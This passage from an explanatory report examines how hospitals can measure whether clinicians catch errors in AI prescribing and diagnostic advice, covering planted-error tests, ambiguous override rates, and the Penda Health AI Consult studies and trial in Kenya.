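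The formula treats every decision as independent, but a doctor who misses one error is probably more likely to miss the next. Statisticians allow for this by multiplying the sample size by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of errors each doctor sees and ρ is how similar one doctor's results are to each other. With five errors per doctor and a ρ of 0.1, the multiplier is 1.4, so the hospital needs about 135 errors, spread across 27 doctors. If five doctors saw 27 errors each, the total would still be 135, but the result would be only as precise as one from about 38 independent errors.

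The wrong override rate must be measured much more precisely, because it applies to the 95% of recommendations that are correct. If it rises from 2% to 3%, the break-even catch rate rises from 38% to 57%. With a measured catch rate of 50%, review would therefore help at the lower override rate and do harm at the higher one. Estimating a 2% rate to within one percentage point takes about 750 correct recommendations, and 27 doctors with 45 each would provide 1,215.

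### Why an override rate is ambiguous

Hospitals can get an override rate from their record systems almost for free, so they may be tempted to use it instead. But the rate mixes caught errors with wrong overrides, so two clinics can have the same rate and very different results. In this invented example, the software is wrong in 100 of 1,000 cases at both clinics, and rejecting a wrong recommendation always leads to a suitable drug:

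| Per 1,000 recommendations | Clinic A | Clinic B |
|---|---|---|
| Overrides | 80 | 80 |
| Wrong recommendations rejected | 71 | 26 |
| Correct recommendations wrongly rejected | 9 | 54 |
| Final errors | 38 | 128 |

Doctors' review removes most of the errors at clinic A and adds 28 errors at clinic B, but the two clinics' dashboards would be identical. A falling override rate is also ambiguous, since it could mean that the software has improved, that doctors have learned when to trust it, or that they have stopped checking.

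Reviewing only overrides would show that most of those at clinic B were mistakes, but would miss the wrong recommendations that doctors accepted. The pharmacists should therefore also sample accepted recommendations. In a random sample of 200, they would find about six errors at clinic A and 16 at clinic B.

Overrides also don't capture cases where a missing alert falsely reassures the clinician, which the evaluation framework *MDEF-AI* lists as a separate problem. The hospital therefore also has to sample patients without alerts.

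### Cost, planted errors and updates

The most serious objection is probably the time these evaluations take. *Systematic review and longitudinal analysis of implementing Artificial Intelligence*, which covers software that predicts when hospital patients will deteriorate, found that silent evaluations took 4.4 months on average and small clinical trials 10.1 months. In the antibiotic example, 4.4 months of silent running would produce 1,760 recommendations. If two pharmacists each judged every recommendation, taking five minutes each time, they would spend about 290 hours in total.

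The planted-error test takes comparatively little staff time. At two minutes per order, 27 doctors would need 45 hours in total, plus the time to prepare the cases. A hospital that can't run all five stages should therefore be reluctant to drop this one. The hospital can also judge a random sample of the silent recommendations instead of all of them. A controlled trial makes sense for a tool that thousands of hospitals will use, but is hard to justify for a reminder about a blood test.

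Delay also keeps patients from benefiting if the software is good. But the stages can overlap, and a hospital that finds a serious fault during the simulation does not have to run the pilot.

Planting errors in a training copy of the record system avoids endangering patients. Deceiving clinicians is harder to avoid, because doctors who know which session contains errors will look harder than usual. One compromise is for doctors to agree in advance to occasional tests without knowing which sessions contain errors. Vasey and colleagues regard clinicians as study participants, which supports asking for that consent. The hospital should also promise not to discipline doctors over their individual results, because doctors who fear discipline may reject anything doubtful, which would inflate the catch rate.

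A third difficulty is that developers may update a model before a ten-month trial of it ends. Yang, Liu and Liu (2026), in *A Futures Framework for Clinical AI Governance*, point out that regulators designed their approval systems for fairly stable products. The FDA lets developers agree on some changes in advance, but this works best when the changes are planned and limited. A new language model may behave differently in ways nobody planned.

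Repeating all five stages for every update would be unrealistic. The hospital could instead run the new version on its stored cases and look at the recommendations that changed. If the update only corrects old mistakes, a short review may be enough, though the hospital should recalculate the catch rate for the errors that remain. If the update introduces a new kind of mistake or changes what doctors see on the screen, the hospital should repeat the simulation, which takes days rather than months. A developer that updates its model every few weeks may object even to that, but without the simulation, neither the developer nor the hospital would know how well doctors catch the current version's errors.

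## A live study of AI advice in Kenyan primary care

Penda Health, a private network of 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, has tested an AI tool with real patients in an internal audit, a rollout to half its clinicians and a randomised trial. The tool, AI Consult, uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to check clinicians' decisions during a visit, and the clinician decides what to do. Most visits are with clinical officers, who train for three years, complete a supervised internship and then diagnose and prescribe on their own.

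### What happens during a visit

Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, describe the version that Penda introduced in January 2025. The clinician types notes into the electronic record as usual. Each time she finishes a key section and moves to another, the system sends her notes so far to GPT-4o, along with a summary of local guidelines. The checks follow the order of a visit: vital signs and main complaint, history and examination, tests, diagnosis, and treatment.

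A green tick means the model has flagged nothing. A yellow bell means a moderate concern, which the clinician can open or ignore. A red warning interrupts her, and she has to acknowledge it before continuing. If she has prescribed an antibiotic for a viral cold, for example, she can remove it, and the model will check the new plan. She can also acknowledge the warning and leave the prescription unchanged.

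Penda first tried running the check when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often already explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to take back.

An earlier version of AI Consult gave advice only when the clinician clicked a button. *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* (Obong’o, Njenga and colleagues, 2026) found that its use rose from 4% to 47% of visits over eight months, but clinicians tended to skip it when a case looked familiar. That is a serious weakness in a safety check, because a clinician who is confident and wrong won't ask for help. WNYC's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* describes a clinical officer who says AI Consult helped her find an infant's heart problem she would otherwise have missed.

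### Errors with and without AI Consult

Penda randomly gave about half the clinicians at each of 15 clinics access to AI Consult. The study covered 20,589 visits with the tool and 18,990 without it, between January 30 and April 18, 2025. In the visits without it, the software ran silently so the researchers could see which warnings it would have shown.

A panel of 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, then rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which group each came from. They scored four parts of each visit from 1 to 5, and a score of 1 or 2 counted as an error. The table shows the results from March 1 onward, after a month for clinicians to get used to the tool. The error rates are approximate and were calculated from the reductions that Korom and colleagues published.

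| Part of the visit | Errors without AI | Errors with AI | Relative reduction (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 28% | 19% | 31.8% (21.9 to 40.5) |
| Investigations | 35% | 31% | 10.3% (1.0 to 18.8) |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16.0% (6.9 to 24.2) |
| Treatment | 57% | 49% | 12.7% (6.8 to 18.3) |

Preventing one treatment error in every 14 visits would be a large gain for a tool that costs a few cents per patient. But the raters still found treatment errors in about half of the visits with AI, so either care at the clinics was often poor or the raters were strict.

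Two raters judging the same visit agreed on whether it contained an error only modestly more often than chance would produce (a kappa of 0.22 to 0.29, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Because the raters didn't know which group each visit was in, random disagreement is more likely to have hidden a benefit than to have created one.

A more serious problem is that the raters saw only the notes. AI Consult prompts clinicians to write more, and by the end of the study the typical note was about 600 characters long with the tool and 490 without it. A clinician who had always asked about allergies but only now wrote down the answer would appear to have improved.

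OpenAI funded the study, helped to analyse and report it, and selected the raters, and seven of the 18 authors worked there. AI Consult runs on OpenAI's model, though OpenAI says Penda built the tool itself. Hiding the groups from the raters protects against favouritism in individual scores, but not in the choice of what to measure. Ratings by OpenAI's models showed a bigger reduction in treatment errors, of 19% to 22%. That could be because the notes had already been revised to pass checks by a similar model.

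### Coaching and unresolved warnings

In the first month, AI Consult reduced treatment errors by only 4.3% (confidence interval −3.0 to 11.1) and diagnostic errors by 6.4% (−5.6 to 17.1). Penda saw a likely reason in its "left in red" rate, the share of visits in which the model's last check of any section was still red. This rate was initially 35% to 40% in both groups, so clinicians who saw the warnings were resolving hardly any more problems than those who didn't.

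Penda's managers read a selection of the warnings, judged most of them sound and began coaching. Respected colleagues at each clinic explained how they used the tool. Managers showed each clinician their left-in-red rate and how it compared with their peers' rates, and praised those who did well. The rate dropped to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at 40% among those without it.

Coaching probably explains much of the larger effect on treatment errors, but Penda also made the software faster and adjusted its warning thresholds during the first month. Chance may also explain part of the effect, because the confidence intervals for the two periods overlap.

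The study gives unusually clear evidence that oversight needs managing. In the first month, clinicians already had the software and the authority to change a decision, but the warnings made little difference. A clinician might leave a warning red because she never saw it, didn't read it or had good reason to disagree, and her manager would need to respond differently in each case. Coaching also didn't work for everyone. Among the clinicians who left warnings red most often, the early improvement had partly disappeared by the end of the study.

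The left-in-red rate would make a poor target on its own. The raters found a treatment error in 68% of visits where the treatment warning stayed red, so in the other 32% the clinician may have been right to ignore it. If managers reward clinicians for clearing warnings, some clinicians will clear mistaken warnings too. The raters also found treatment errors in 34% of visits that ended with a green tick for treatment, and a clinician who takes the tick as approval could easily miss them.

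### Patients' reports and safety incidents

Penda phones patients eight days after a visit. Among those treated by clinicians with AI Consult, 3.8% said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% of those whose clinicians didn't have it. Chance could easily explain the difference, and only about 39% of patients answered. Most people who visit a primary care clinic recover whatever the clinician does, so a study needs very many patients to detect an improvement.

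Other signs of patient satisfaction can be misleading. Patients who received unsuitable medicines were less likely to seek care elsewhere (7.9%) than those who received only suitable ones (12.3%), perhaps because they got the drug they wanted.

Staff filed 12 safety reports during the study, seven of them about patients in the AI group. Penda's reviewers found no case in which the advice had created a new risk, but they found three in the AI group where following it would probably have prevented or reduced harm. In one of these, an infant died after the model had repeatedly recommended oxygen and a check of the child's breathing. The clinician may never have seen those warnings, because the display was unreliable in the first weeks.

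Twelve reports from nearly 40,000 visits are weak evidence that the advice was harmless, because staff can report only the harm they notice.

### The randomised trial

A trial designed to measure patient outcomes followed almost immediately. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) randomised 103 clinical officers at all 16 clinics and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency care and suffering harm from a missed diagnosis. Six Kenyan family physicians judged the cases without knowing which group each belonged to.

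Treatment failed in 2.2% of patients with AI Consult and 2.0% without it. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The adjustment matters because the mix of clinics differed between the groups. One clinic contributed 1,088 patients to the AI group and 401 to the other.

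The trial was too small to settle the question. Agweyu and colleagues designed it to detect a halving of treatment failure, from 2% to 1%. Their best estimate was five fewer failures per 1,000 patients. Reliably detecting a drop from 2% to 1.5% would take roughly 32,000 patients under the trial's assumptions, and detecting a modest change in hospital admissions or deaths would take more than 100,000.

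The physicians again rated the diagnoses and treatment plans in the AI group's notes higher. But the trial found no clear difference in several actual decisions, such as prescribing antibiotics correctly for fever or diagnosing high blood pressure, though some of these comparisons involved few patients. Spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 cents per patient, while running the model cost 4 cents per patient.

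The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* calls the tool safe, as does the abstract of the trial report. But in the report's discussion section, Agweyu and colleagues warn that the lack of a difference does not prove equal safety, because the trial could not detect rare harms. The Gates Foundation funded the trial. OpenAI had given Penda computing credits but had no role in the trial's design or analysis. Two of the researchers hold stock options in Penda.

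### Whether clinicians rejected the bad advice

The trial's physicians also reviewed 1,000 red warnings. They considered 92% of them safe and appropriate and 4% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians fully followed the advice in 20% of cases, partly followed it in 57% and ignored it in 23%. The reviewers thought 72% of these decisions were unjustified. Since nearly all the advice was good, the clinicians' usual mistake was probably to follow too little of it. The dermatology physicians who rejected CORA's correct answers made the same mistake.

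*Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), a study of the earlier, on-request version, comes closer to measuring a catch rate. Physicians reviewed 1,469 visits and found potentially harmful advice in 115. Clinicians did not act on it in 48 of those visits, a catch rate of 42% (confidence interval 33% to 51%), and adopted it fully or partly in the other 67. Good advice removed or reduced a risk in 118 visits, only 22% of those in which the clinician's first notes contained a risk.

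The true catch rate might be higher, because in many of the most serious cases the model's advice supported a mistake already in the clinician's notes. In those cases, she may have been keeping to her own plan rather than following new advice.

Penda's own staff had earlier audited 100 cases from this version and found no unsafe advice. If the true rate were the 7.8% that the later reviewers found, the chance of seeing none in 100 cases would be about 1 in 3,000, so the two groups almost certainly applied different standards.

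A Nigerian study raises further doubts about judging care from notes. In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) had health workers at two clinics in Kano draft a plan for each patient, then revise it after reading a language model's comments. A physician examined and treated the same patient, and later compared the two plans without knowing which was which. The workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients. Academic physicians who read the notes preferred the revised plans, but the physicians who had examined the patients saw little or no improvement. Laboratory tests showed no significant gain in detecting malaria, urinary infections or anaemia.

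The health workers followed about a third of the recommendations and were barely better than chance at picking the ones that brought their plans closer to the physician's. Their plans didn't affect treatment, so they may have been less careful than usual. The study also tested a different tool from AI Consult. Still, it shows that notes can improve without care improving.

Other randomised trials from 2026, including the one on referrals to specialists, tested chatbots rather than tools that check clinicians' decisions, so they don't show how well clinicians would handle warnings about their own plans.

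### What advice after the first judgement adds

In both Kenya and Nigeria, clinicians committed to a decision before they saw the AI's advice. Unlike showing the advice first, this prevents a clinician from skipping her own assessment and means a busy clinic needs to interrupt her only when the AI's advice differs from her decision. It also leaves a record of what she would have done alone.

Giving advice after the clinician has decided doesn't seem to make clinicians good at rejecting wrong advice, judging by the 42% catch rate and the results from Kano. None of these studies compared advice given before the decision with advice given after it, so they can't show whether the order helped. The model's input also includes the clinician's reasoning, which makes its response more likely to support her mistakes.

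The tool may also teach clinicians something. The share of visits in which the model's first check of at least one section was red fell from 45% to 35% in the AI group and hardly changed in the other group. Clinicians may have learned to avoid common errors, or just to write notes that avoided red ratings. Taking the tool away for a few weeks and examining their decisions would help to distinguish these explanations.

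### Hospitals with other staff

Penda's benefit would probably be smaller in a hospital full of specialists. If treatment errors occur in 10% of cases there, a 12.7% relative reduction would prevent about one error per 100 patients, compared with seven at Penda. False warnings would take up just as much time. In the 2025 study, the typical visit lasted 16.4 minutes with the tool and 13.0 without it, though in the later trial visits took 11 minutes in both groups.

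Hospital decisions also involve more people. A junior doctor may receive a warning about a plan that her consultant chose on the ward round, and she may not feel free to change it. A hospital would have to decide who receives each warning and who can act on it. Penda's practical lessons should transfer more easily, especially the need to advise clinicians before they announce a plan and to find out why they ignore advice.

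### Evidence that a scheme could require

Kenya's device regulator decided that AI Consult was outside its scope, so Penda and its partners gathered this evidence without a regulator requiring it. An assurance scheme could reasonably require the cheaper parts of this evidence from any hospital with a similar tool. For each visit, the hospital should save the clinician's first decision, the advice and the final decision, which its software can do automatically. Clinicians independent of both the hospital and the developer should then review a random sample of visits, including some without a warning, and report how often staff followed good advice and rejected bad advice. The review of 1,469 visits measured the catch rate to within about nine percentage points, so smaller hospitals would need to pool their cases.

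The scheme could also ask who monitors unresolved warnings and what that person has changed as a result. A hospital that had the figures but had never acted on them would be in the same position as Penda in its first month.

Having a second clinician examine patients, as in Kano, is expensive, but a developer could do it for a few hundred patients at two or three sites before claiming that its tool improves decisions. A 32,000-person trial of patient outcomes is too much to ask of one hospital, but reasonable to ask of a developer that sells to hundreds of hospitals and wants to advertise better outcomes.
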